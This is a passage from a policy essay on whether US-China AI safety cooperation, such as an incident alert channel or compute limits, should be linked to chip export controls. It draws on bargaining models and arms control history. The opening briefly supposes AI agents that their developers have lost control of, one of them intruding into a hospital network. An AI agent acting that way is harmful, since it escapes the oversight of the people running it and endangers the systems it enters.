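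The reverse case is harder. If an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model entered an Ohio hospital's network, the developer in China might have no logs and no way to stop it, because anyone could be running the model, including an American company. Bessent's description covers incidents involving each side's own models, which leaves unclear whether Beijing would have to send an alert about a model it could not monitor, or whether Washington would have to send one about a Chinese model. Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysia raise a similar problem, because an agent they lost control of would appear to come from Malaysia, which is not part of the channel.

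## Linking AI safety to trade or keeping the two apart

The United States proposed the incident channel during a trade negotiation, so trade officials are discussing AI safety, but Washington is not offering chips in return. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the September talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

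Linkage would make progress on AI safety depend on concessions in trade. The alternative, compartmentalization, keeps an issue in its own channel so that disputes elsewhere do not stop it. The better approach depends on what each side would have to do under an agreement. Incident alerts help both governments and are safer kept separate from trade. A limit on AI development might hurt China more than it helps, in which case Beijing would want something in return.

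### How linkage can create a deal

Governments often link issues to apply pressure. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most of the well-known cases of their time, countries were trying to use their bargaining power on one issue to gain leverage on others. They added that two countries that value issues differently can both gain by settling them together, just as people gain by exchanging goods.

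As an example with invented numbers, suppose easing American chip controls is worth +6 to China and −4 to the United States, and a safety limit on AI development is worth +5 to the United States and −3 to China. Having no agreement is worth 0 to each.

| Agreement | Value to China | Value to the US | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eased chip controls alone | +6 | −4 | The US refuses |
| Safety limit alone | −3 | +5 | China refuses |
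| Both together | +3 | +1 | Both accept |
| Incident alerts alone | +1 | +1 | Both accept |
| Alerts, but only with eased chip controls | +7 | −3 | The US refuses |

The chips are a form of payment for the safety limit. Washington could get the limit without easing chip controls if it paid Beijing an amount worth between 3 and 5, but governments rarely pay their rivals in cash. Washington also wouldn't have to ease every control. If half the easing had half the value, China would break even on the combined deal and the United States would gain 3. Any amount of easing from half to full would leave the United States better off and China no worse off.

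*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius 1983) showed that adding an issue can create or eliminate a range of terms both sides would accept. In the last row of the table, adding chips eliminates that range. Both governments want the alerts, but if Beijing also insists on chips, Washington does better with no deal.

### Why the safety half falls with the trade half

If the Commerce Department restores the chip controls while the combined deal is in force, China loses its +6 but still bears the −3, so it abandons the safety limit and goes back to 0. Washington also drops to 0 from the +1 it had while supplying chips, though it may have hoped to keep the limit, worth +5, without supplying them.

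China could also undermine the deal by secretly breaking the limit while still receiving chips, which would give it +6 and the United States −4 until somebody noticed. China could abandon the limit overnight, but the United States could not easily take back chips it had already delivered, so Washington would want to release them in instalments. Beijing would worry that the instalments might stop, and with some reason, since the United States blocked and then re-licensed Nvidia's H20 within a few months of 2025.

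Even if the package included incident alerts, China would still leave once the chips stopped, because it would get −3 from the limit and +1 from the alerts, a total of −2. The alerts would then end as well.

Linkage can also help enforce an agreement. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, a theoretical preprint, describes this as using spare enforcement power. If a country values one agreement too much to risk losing it, the threat to end that agreement can also deter it from cheating on another. It is less clear how often this works in practice. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, pointed out that scholars had claimed linkage makes countries more likely to reach agreements and stick to them, but had little direct or systematic evidence for either claim.

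### Two agreements that could each stand alone

Linking two agreements can be a mistake even when both are good. *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2019) models two countries that cooperate on two issues without knowing how well either issue will turn out. Each country later learns privately whether each issue has gone well or badly for it. It can then leave one agreement and keep the other if the two are separate, but must stay in both or leave both if they are linked. When either country leaves an agreement, both get nothing from it.

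Let q be the probability that an issue turns out well for a country. G₁ and G₂ are the country's gains from the two issues if they go well, and B₁ and B₂ are its losses, written as negative numbers, if they go badly. Linking is better only if a good result on either issue outweighs a bad result on the other, and if

q(G₁ + G₂) + (2 − q)(B₁ + B₂) > 0.

For example, if each issue is worth +3 when it goes well and −1 when it goes badly, an 80% chance of success makes linked agreements worth 4.2 to each country on average and separate ones 3.8. With a 40% chance, linked agreements are worth about 0.8 and separate ones about 1.0. Linking is worth more once the chance of success is above 50%.

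Linkage keeps a country in an agreement that has disappointed it. That is worthwhile when its partner is probably benefiting, but much less so when the partner is probably disappointed too. Long and colleagues also found that linkage is most likely to work when cooperation on each of the two issues is about equally likely to succeed. By that reasoning, it would be unwise to tie incident alerts, which require little from either government, to a chip dispute that the two have failed to settle for four years.

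The model assumes that each agreement is worth signing on its own, so it doesn't cover the swap of chips for a safety limit, where neither half is worth signing alone. It also assumes that the two issues go wrong independently. But a crisis over Taiwan could derail trade and AI talks together, and linkage becomes less attractive when failures tend to coincide.

### Kissinger and Congress

President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, made linkage a policy towards Moscow, but neither government let the Vietnam War stop an arms deal it wanted. In 1969 Nixon and Kissinger tried to make arms talks depend on Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East. The Soviets gave little help, and the talks opened that November anyway. In May 1972 Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, two weeks before he was due in Moscow. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev,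 could have retaliated, but he received Nixon on schedule and they signed the first agreements limiting nuclear arms.

Congress then added its own linkage. Nixon had promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs in 1972, but a law of January 1975 made them conditional on freedom to emigrate, mainly for the benefit of Soviet Jews. Moscow rejected the trade agreement within days. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, though the tariff dispute was probably not the only reason. The trade and emigration parts of the bargain failed together, as in the example. The arms talks, which were not part of the bargain, continued.

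Nixon had more success with linkage against an ally. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) describes how the administration got Japan to restrict textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945. Japan depended on the United States for its security, so this was the use of power that Tollison and Willett had in mind. But Nixon and Kissinger refused to link textiles and security for Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, despite having similar leverage. Musgrave concludes that a president's freedom of action may matter more for resisting linkage than for forcing it.

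MacCarthy and Schonander note that members of Congress want to legislate tough new limits on what American companies can sell to China and on who can use American technology in other countries' data centres. If those limits became law, Trump might no longer be able to offer Beijing relief from them, which would complicate any trade of chips for safety.

### Arms control under economic pressure

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. Carter responded in January 1980 by asking the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty and by restricting grain sales to the Soviet Union.

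The Senate never voted on SALT II, but the treaty may have been failing even before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Days before the invasion, the Senate Armed Services Committee had concluded that the treaty was against American security interests. Although the treaty never gained legal force, much of the restraint lasted for years. Each government said it would observe the limits as long as the other did, and the United States did not openly exceed them until 1986.

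President Ronald Reagan's first term is a better precedent, because his administration held arms talks with the Soviet Union while restricting its access to American technology. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned the sale of American equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign companies that used American technology, much as the foreign direct product rule now does for chips. Eleven days later, American and Soviet negotiators opened talks in Geneva on reducing their long-range nuclear weapons.

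The Soviets did walk out of separate talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983, but they did so over the arrival of new American missiles in Europe, a year after Reagan had lifted the pipeline ban. The two governments signed a treaty abolishing those missiles in 1987, with Western controls on advanced technology still in place. So decoupling doesn't always prevent an agreement, even a demanding one with inspections. But Reagan could keep arms control and trade apart more easily than AI negotiators could, because nobody was selling the Soviet Union the missiles that the treaty covered.

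Russia's suspension of New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, shows how a wider conflict can damage verification. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, complaining that Western flight bans and visa rules prevented its inspectors from travelling to the United States. President Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine.

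Russia stopped the treaty's inspections and data exchanges, but said it would respect the caps and keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. That is encouraging for an AI incident channel, since these simple notices had their own legal basis and continued after the inspections stopped. The dispute over travel also suggests that an AI agreement would need to guarantee visas and flights for its inspectors, or a later sanction could stop inspections by accident.

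### Why China has suspended talks

China has used linkage too. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington and cancelled several military meetings. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control, after only one round, because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In both cases China wanted to penalize the United States for its actions on Taiwan, not for anything in the talks themselves.

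Neither suspension was a response to chip controls. The United States imposed its first broad controls in October 2022, while the climate talks were suspended, and Xi still agreed to restart the talks when he met Biden five weeks later. Xi and Biden also issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons four months after China suspended the arms control talks. On this record, a crisis over Taiwan is more likely than a chip rule to stop the AI Dialogue.

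The record may be less reassuring than it looks, because China's diplomats ran those talks, while its trade officials run the AI Dialogue. That makes the dialogue an obvious thing for China to suspend in response to a chip rule.

Chinese officials have also argued that separation doesn't work. In September 2021 John Kerry, the American climate envoy, was trying to protect climate cooperation from other disputes. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told him that an oasis of cooperation surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too.

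Wang's remark can be read as a prediction that hostility would gradually ruin cooperation, or as a warning that Beijing would make climate talks depend on American behaviour. The warning was more accurate, since Beijing suspended the talks within a year. The prediction was too pessimistic, at least over the next few years. The two countries issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow two months after the remark, and they resumed the suspended talks in 2022 although relations remained poor. American negotiators can keep an issue separate from other disputes only while China also wants to.

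### Parallel action

Some Americans would avoid the problem by not bargaining. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does. The two governments would tell each other about emerging threats and about ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities. Binding agreements would be welcome, but the approach would not depend on them.

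Parallel action avoids the collapse in the worked example because neither side acts in exchange for anything. If the US tightened chip controls, China would have no reason to stop testing its own models. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, doesn't rely on trust either. American officials could not take a Chinese counterpart's word that China was testing for some danger, but they could often tell from a detailed conversation whether anyone there had thought hard about it.

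Sheehan would probably share a safety method even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. If technical exchanges looked too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing. Americans could also learn from how China makes developers register and test models, without adopting China's censorship.

MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep bargaining out of the talks. They would exclude any deal that gave China more powerful chips in exchange for restricting its open-source models, and any promise by one side to restrain AI development only if the other did the same. They accept that Washington should not use safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do, which is the aim of its export controls. Pressing China to abandon open-source models would do that, and it would be odd coming from a government that encourages such models at home.

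Keeping AI safety talks separate from trade has support among people who disagree about export controls. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter export controls, would keep them out of the AI talks and doesn't think that escalating them would prevent cooperation on safety. Out of concern about AI risk, Thorbecke argues that governments should not exchange chip access or tariff truces for promises about dangers that cross borders.

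In the example, though, parallel action produces only steps that are already worth more than 0 to the country taking them, which includes alerts but not a safety limit worth −3 to China. If Chinese officials learned through talks that a danger was greater than they had thought, they might come to see the limit as worthwhile for its own sake. Sheehan concedes that parallel action could be insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

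If parallel action falls short, racing is the most likely reason. Each government might prefer that both slow down, yet refuse to slow down alone. Parallel action cannot solve that problem, because each side's choice depends on the other's. But the two could address it without involving trade, by exchanging one limit on AI for another and leaving chip controls alone. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged limits on missiles in the same way. McGuire's proposal is close to this, pairing some constraints on Chinese AI development with modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think even that is too much to expect from the talks for now.

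### Keeping trade disputes out of an alert channel

Incident alerts are the clearest case for keeping AI safety separate from trade. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that shared vulnerability would make a notification channel for AI in military command systems "self-enforcing", whereas economic dependence made tariffs self-defeating. Neither government gains from a catastrophic AI failure in the other country, so both have a reason to use the channel without any reward.

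"Self-enforcing" is too strong because fear of sanctions can discourage alerts. If an alert is worth +1 to China but would bring American sanctions worth −2 on the Chinese company responsible, the net value of sending it is −1, so Beijing stays silent. In that case, the trade dispute has damaged the alert channel even though nobody formally linked the two.

Keeping chips off the agenda would not fix this unless the governments also promised not to use an alert as grounds for sanctions or new export controls. They could still punish a company based on evidence they found themselves, since otherwise a company could escape the consequences of an attack just by reporting it.

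Beijing also needs a separate forum to raise its objections to chip controls. CSIS recommends talks on export controls, covering how governments add goods and companies to their lists, how they remove companies, how they check who is using a product, and how far their rules reach abroad. Although the proposal is about trade, it could help the safety talks by giving China less reason to bring up chip controls in meetings about AI risk, as it did in Geneva.

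### The case for trading chips for safety

According to Financial Radars' *Op-Ed*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby wants Washington to scrap its chip controls in exchange for a joint strategy with China to keep advanced AI away from rogue states and terrorists. His model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argues that the controls have failed to stop China from building powerful models and that Chinese executives and scholars seem worried about AI safety.

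But if the controls have done so little, removing them isn't worth much to Beijing. If easing them were worth only +2 to China and a safety limit were worth −3, the deal would leave China at −1 and it would refuse. The United States may not need to offer as much as Mallaby proposes, because keeping AI from terrorists is already in China's interest and Beijing might agree to it without a concession. The chips would be more useful in exchange for something China does not already want, provided China still values them enough to accept the trade.

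CSIS objects that the United States loses credibility when it trades away controls it once called essential to national security. Allies have less reason to join the next set of controls if they expect Washington to reverse course and leave them to bear the consequences. Trading controls for AI safety commitments would be easier to defend than trading them for rare earths or soybeans, because safety is itself a security goal. Allies would still want to know whether Washington could restore controls on the chips if China broke its promise.

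Sheehan objects that AI safety changes constantly and needs sustained effort, so a government that took part only to get chips would do the work badly. This is convincing for research and testing, where a reluctant partner can attend every meeting and contribute nothing useful, but less so for a limit that outsiders can check. If inspectors could confirm that China had kept its training runs below an agreed size, it would matter much less whether China had agreed out of fear of AI or to get chips.

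### When the agreement regulates the chips

The two governments can discuss alerts without mentioning chip sales, but not a limit on compute, because chip sales determine how much compute China has and therefore how much it would give up under a limit.

A cap of 100 units of compute per training run would hold back only the United States if its largest possible run were 300 units and China's were 80. If Washington then sold China enough chips to reach 150, the cap would hold back both countries. The −3 in the first example would therefore become a larger loss as China bought more chips. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* finds that linkage makes cooperation harder when issues are complements, meaning that progress on one makes the other more valuable. Chip sales and a cap are probably complements for Washington, because the more chips China has, the more Washington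 gains by limiting their use.

The preprint suggests that governments may do better to give such issues to separate, independent agencies. The United States comes close to this because different departments handle chip rules and AI talks, though both answer to the president. But separate agencies could undermine a cap. Suppose China had reached 150 and accepted the cap of 100, and the Commerce Department then cut off enough chips to reduce it to 80. The department might call that an ordinary export control. Beijing would say that Washington had denied it compute the agreement allowed, and would have little reason to keep to the agreement itself.

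An agreement on compute would therefore have to include some rules about supply. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does this for nuclear goods. It promises civilian technology, and it lets members sell nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only under international inspection. Because these rules are part of the treaty, an exporter cannot ignore them over a separate quarrel with the buyer. An AI agreement could treat chips the same way and leave tariffs, farm goods and flights to the trade negotiators. Washington changed its chip rules alone three days before the Shenzhen summit, and it would have to give up some of its freedom to do that.

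## Whether control of chips and minerals can buy a safety agreement

Chinese AI companies want more American chips than they can get, which gives Washington something to bargain with. So far it has eased its export controls in exchange for rare earths, a truce and a share of Nvidia's sales revenue. A safety commitment would be harder to get, mainly because Beijing has little reason to think that Washington would ease the controls in return.

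### How trade gives some governments power over others

Chip controls use other countries' reliance on a shared network to coerce them, a practice described in *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). Companies tend to choose suppliers and services that many others already use, so trade, finance and data come to pass through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut rivals off from it (the chokepoint effect).

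A government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies involved. Farrell and Newman compared SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers, with the internet. As long as they agreed, the United States and its European allies could monitor SWIFT and exclude countries from it. On the internet, the United States could collect data from its technology companies but had no legal means to make them cut off other countries.

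The foreign direct product rule gives Washington the legal means to control chips, though in practice it still needs help from the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments. China acquired similar powers over minerals more recently. CSIS notes that China modelled its 2020 Export Control Law heavily on the American system, and that in 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium, germanium and several other materials.

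A country's power from controlling a supply hub tends to weaken with use, because other countries rely on the hub only while it does them more good than harm. In 2018 Washington barred American suppliers from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. According to Farrell and Newman, that decision seems to have made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers, four years before the first broad controls on AI chips.

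### When a threat can buy a concession

Suppose Washington threatens to restrict chips unless China accepts a limit on AI development. L is what the restriction would cost China. The probability that Washington imposes it is p if China refuses and q if China complies. Refusing costs China p × L on average. Complying costs q × L plus C, the cost of the concession itself. China does better by conceding when

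C < (p − q) × L.

The right-hand side measures Washington's leverage, because a concession that costs China more than this is not worth making. The table uses invented numbers.

| Situation | L | p | q | Leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complying would probably bring relief | 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 7 |
| Restrictions would probably come anyway | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| American policy is unpredictable whatever China does | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
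| Fear of retaliation may stop Washington from acting | 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Substitutes have replaced 60% of what China would lose | 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

If China would lose 3 by accepting the safety limit, only the first threat is strong enough to make it accept. In the second row, China wants the chips just as much, but conceding would hardly improve its chances of getting them. An assurance, meaning a promise to withhold or lift a restriction if the other side complies, increases leverage by lowering q.

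Washington already restricts exports of its best chips to China, so most of its leverage would have to come from offering to ease those controls. The formula still applies, where p is the chance that a control stays in place if China refuses and q is the chance that it stays even if China complies.

For the chips China most wants, q looks very high. Feith writes that the Trump administration's main policy is still to keep America's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, out of China. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries. If Beijing believes these controls are permanent, p and q are both close to 1 and the leverage is close to 0. The controls could still slow Chinese AI, but they would give China little reason to sign a safety agreement.

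Many of the Americans who support AI talks would also keep q high, because they oppose trading chips for safety. McGuire's case for "maximum pressure" in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rests on making Beijing fear a wider American lead, not on offering to lift the controls. There may be good reasons to refuse relief, but a government that has ruled it out cannot also offer it in exchange for a safety agreement.

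### How much American chips are worth to China

China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, according to McGuire. A rough check gives a similar figure. TSMC's capacity for advanced chips is over 11 times that of Huawei and SMIC, and Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. Multiplying these ratios puts Chinese output at between 1% and 2% of the American level, assuming that TSMC and SMIC devote similar shares of their capacity to AI.

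Spending on data centres suggests a smaller gap. American firms spent ten times as much as Chinese firms in 2025, which would put China nearer 10%. McGuire's figure covers only what China makes for itself, while the spending also paid for imported chips, buildings and power. China's share of the compute in use is therefore probably higher than 2%, partly because of imported hardware that Washington could try to cut off.

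McGuire puts China eight months behind in AI and thinks much tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. On those figures, L would be a further delay of 10 to 16 months. This forecast depends on Washington closing the routes by which Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American chips. McGuire also points out that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. They have a reason to say so if they want the controls lifted, but it also means admitting a weakness, which a government that preaches self-reliance would rather not do.

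Smuggling reduces L, because a restriction hurts China less if its companies can get round it. The *Secure Line Readout* (2026) from FDD Action, a group that campaigns for tighter controls, cites an American indictment over more than $2.5 billion worth of diverted Nvidia servers. That is slightly more than Nvidia earned from licensed sales of its Hopper chips to China in its latest quarter. The case shows that smugglers can get round the controls, and that some buyers want the chips badly enough to break the law.

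### Why China left H200 chips in Hong Kong

Chinese companies were eager to buy Nvidia's H200, but their government let few of the chips in. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that customers might have ordered more than two million. Regulators asked some firms to pause their orders while officials decided how many Chinese chips each buyer would also have to purchase. Tom's Hardware later reported that in January 2026 Beijing gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total.

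The permission seems to have had little effect. According to the newsletter AI Central, customs officers were told that same month to block H200 imports. Beijing wanted companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, while the American licences required the chips to stay in China, so no buyer could satisfy both governments.

Some chips did get through. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, which include the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. It then stopped shipping them, and Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, did not explain why.

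Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s is therefore better evidence of Beijing's preferences than of the companies' own. Beijing may think Chinese chips are now good enough, in which case L is small. Or it may be keeping L small on purpose. A company that builds its data centres around Nvidia's chips and software has more to lose from the next cutoff, so every H200 that China imports gives Washington some leverage back.

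The second explanation fits better with Beijing's other purchasing rules. AI Central reports that Shanghai and other cities had begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese makers. Beijing would have less need for such quotas if it considered domestic chips good enough. Under either explanation, the H200 would be a weak offer in exchange for a safety agreement. Beijing might value Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment more, but Washington least wants to sell those.

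### How a cutoff uses up leverage

Companies keep their investments in substitutes after a cutoff ends. A customer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips gains less from Nvidia's return than it lost when Nvidia left. Offering to lift an old restriction therefore gives a government less leverage than threatening a new one.

The controls also united Chinese organisations that had disagreed about self-reliance, according to CSIS. Washington added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List between 2014 and 2018, and 264 in 2024. A Chinese manufacturer that preferred American parts could dismiss the risk of losing them at the earlier rate, but it would be reckless to do so now.

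Washington has not yet used some of its strongest threats. Chinese factories make their advanced chips with deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older type than ASML's best. The proposed MATCH Act targets the machines already in China, and FDD Action says that enforcing it could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. That threat could give Washington considerable leverage in a negotiation. But if Congress passes the bill, the president may not be able to promise relief, and while Congress debates it, Chinese factories have a strong reason to stockpile parts.

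L can also grow. Developing and running a leading model takes more compute every year, and the H200 is already a generation behind Blackwell. If American chips improve faster than Chinese ones, a cutoff could harm China more in 2028 than in 2026, even if China has learned to make everything it used to import. People who want to bargain with chips tend to expect L to shrink. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, describes their view that Washington should strike deals before Chinese production catches up, but warns that any forecast of Chinese chipmaking is very uncertain.

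### Chatham House's case against relying on chips

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, for three reasons. Controls are hard to enforce when demand is high and third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serve as grey markets. Developers can improve their models with better algorithms instead of more chips, as DeepSeek did. And countries now compete to spread AI through their economies, which smaller models can help them do, as well as to build the best model.

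The first reason is the strongest, as the server indictment suggests. The second is only partly convincing, because American companies can use better algorithms too, and they have more chips to run them on. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies. The third may even support the opposite conclusion, because spreading AI through an economy means running models for hundreds of millions of people, which takes many chips. Reuters reports that Chinese companies face growing demand for computing power.

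Despite its title, the article is mostly about whether controls can stop China from developing advanced AI, not whether they are useful in a negotiation. A restriction that only slows China by a year could still give the US leverage, because Beijing might make concessions to have it lifted.

Chatham House's complaint about American inconsistency is a stronger objection to the case for leverage. Trump scrapped Biden's worldwide chip rule in May 2025 and later relaxed the controls on the H200, while Congress was trying to tighten them. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* likewise finds mixed signals in January 2026, when Washington reopened H200 sales while Congress was considering limits on renting advanced chips remotely. Chatham House worries mainly about allies who have to plan around these reversals. But the reversals also make it harder to bargain with China, which has little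 to gain by changing its behaviour if it expects controls to come and go for reasons of American politics.

The article recommends adding other controls, such as compute thresholds, limits on who can query a model and checks on cloud customers, because getting round all of them is harder than getting round one. That could raise L, but it would not make clear what China had to do to get the restrictions lifted.

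### China's leverage over rare earths

China has used its own chokepoint, rare earths, more successfully. Manufacturers need these metals for strong magnets, which go into motors, aircraft and weapons. After Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, Beijing began requiring licences to export several of the metals, and shipments slowed at once. In mid-May the US Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's AI chips. China then stopped exporting rare earths entirely, according to CSIS.

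Washington retaliated by restricting chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear bearing on national security. It also suspended existing export licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. The June truce followed within weeks. CSIS found that the United States effectively paused new export controls that might affect China after the second truce that autumn.

Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that China's rare-earth controls "spooked" the Trump administration into a technology détente. The controls were probably not the only cause, since Nvidia's Jensen Huang had lobbied for months to sell the H200. The détente didn't last, because Washington restricted remote access to chips in November 2026.

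The coercion condition helps explain why China did so well in 2025. American manufacturers had few other suppliers, so L was high. China had already shown its willingness to act by stopping the exports. It also asked Washington to withdraw particular measures, most only weeks old, and could restore supplies simply by issuing licences.

China has since done the same to Japan. It imposed export controls in January 2026, and its rare-earth shipments there fell by 78% in the first two months, CSIS reports. Japan processes Chinese rare earths for American defence and semiconductor companies, so a cutoff aimed at Japan could affect them too.

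China's control of minerals affects the prospects for a safety agreement mainly by making American threats less believable. If Washington threatened to cut off chips unless China accepted a limit on AI development, Beijing could threaten to cut off minerals, and Washington might back down (the fourth row of the table). Beijing could in principle use rare earths to demand limits on American AI, but so far it has used them against tariffs and export controls. This leverage should also shrink with use, since customers who keep losing their supplies will pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, though these take years to build.

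### What controls have bought so far

The Stockholm research institute SIPRI says that the Trump administration has used export controls as leverage in wider trade negotiations. In the two truces of 2025, it eased its controls in return for China easing its own on rare earths, and AI safety does not appear in the published terms of either truce. The licences for H200 chips carried security conditions, but Reuters does not report any Chinese commitment to develop AI safely in return. In September 2026 the negotiators left chip controls out of the talks that produced the AI incident channel, so the channel was not exchanged for relief from those controls.

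The nearest precedent for trading chips for safety involves the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft needed American licences to ship components for its partnership with G42, the leading Emirati technology company. Winter-Levy writes that G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment, and that the deal reportedly included security protocols. These concessions were meant mainly to keep American technology away from China and did little to make AI models safer.

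Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would ask for more, proposing that Washington use chip licences to spread safety and security standards. Countries that want American chips might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights from theft, set up safety institutes and check who uses their data centres. In September, China agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents without receiving any chips. The other conditions would be more intrusive, so offering chips might make a difference to whether China accepts them.

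The Emirati deal is a poor guide to bargaining with China. Washington wanted to win the Emirates over and Microsoft wanted to build there, so G42 could be fairly confident that concessions would get it chips. Even so, the licences took a long time, and Emirati sources say Chinese officials used the delay to argue that the United States was an unreliable partner. Beijing would have much better reasons than G42 did to doubt that its concessions would be rewarded.

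### When threats succeed against rivals

American threats usually fail. *When Do Threats Work?* (Pauly 2025) cites three estimates of their success rate, ranging from 18% to 31%. These estimates cover both military and economic threats, and they may understate how well pressure works, because a government that gives way early never receives an open threat. Still, the rates are low for a country that has been the most powerful in the world throughout the period.

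Rivals are especially hard to coerce. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in the 1990s that a government resists sanctions harder when it expects more conflict with the country imposing them, because any concession could be used against it later. That expectation raises C in the coercion condition. China would lose more from a limit on AI development if it expected to face American AI in a war over Taiwan than if it thought the two countries were becoming friendlier.

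Power can make a state's assurances less believable. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro point out in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that a strong state can easily carry out a threat, which raises p, but can just as easily make another demand after the first succeeds, which raises q. More power could therefore increase or reduce its leverage overall. A strong state can lower q by building a reputation for leaving others alone once they comply.

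In a 2018 survey, 1,028 Americans were asked to imagine a future confrontation in which China made demands of the United States. Respondents were more willing to give in when both China's threat and its assurance seemed credible. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable but the assurance less so, while a record of restraint made the assurance more believable. The respondents were ordinary Americans, not Chinese officials, but the results suggest that the problem isn't limited to how Chinese leaders see the United States.

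Washington's record on chips would reassure few people. In June 2025 it implied that it would hold back new controls, but three months later it extended its existing controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies already subject to them. American officials might answer that they never explicitly promised to hold back.

### Making an offer China could believe

Pauly studied attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from building nuclear weapons, and found that these governments gave way more often when they became more confident that doing so would bring relief than when the threats grew. Three problems in these cases would also arise in a trade of chips for AI safety.

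A government that is being punished for several things at once may doubt that giving way on one will bring relief. South Africa's leaders saw no point in giving up their nuclear programme in the 1980s because they expected to remain under sanctions over apartheid. China faces chip controls over its military, sanctions over copied AI models and tariffs over trade. If it accepted a safety limit, Washington could keep every restriction and give a different reason for each. To make a believable offer, the United States would have to specify which chips China would get and exactly what it had to do to get them.

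Someone other than the administration negotiating the deal may also impose the punishment. The Reagan administration tried to keep South Africa's nuclear program separate from apartheid until Congress passed its own sanctions. Before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Obama administration arranged legislation that limited how far Congress could interfere with sanctions relief. That helped to close the deal, but Trump later withdrew from it. He would need a similar arrangement to relax chip controls, but Congress wants them tightened, and Beijing would remember that he abandoned the Iran deal.

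Libya is a more worrying case for anyone considering an American promise. Muammar Qaddafi gave up the country's nuclear programme in 2003 after repeated assurances from Washington and London, and eight years later their air forces helped to overthrow him. Iran shows that fear can sometimes work without assurances. It scaled back its weapons work in 2003 after the invasion of Iraq. But the concession was only partial, and Iran moved some of the programme underground, much as a country could hide a training run.

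The third problem is that complying can reveal things that invite more punishment. Saddam Hussein's Iraq tended to admit only what it thought its enemies already knew. Saddam eventually told advisers that the choice was "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". American and British officials shared some of their intelligence with Libya in advance, so that Qaddafi knew a confession would reveal little new.

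A limit on compute would put China in a similar position. China would have to declare its large data centres, some of which probably contain smuggled Nvidia chips. An honest declaration would give American prosecutors places to investigate and the Commerce Department new names for the Entity List. Before asking for a declaration, Washington would have to decide which violations to overlook, and tell Beijing.

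## Pressure or reassurance before an agreement

The two governments are not yet negotiating over limits on AI development, and Americans who want such limits disagree about how to prepare. Some would tighten export controls until China is too far behind to refuse. Others would first take steps to reassure Beijing that American intentions are not hostile. Which approach is right depends mainly on how much a government would gain by racing while its rival held back. Pressure can reduce that gain, but an agreement would still require some trust.

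### The argument for maximum pressure

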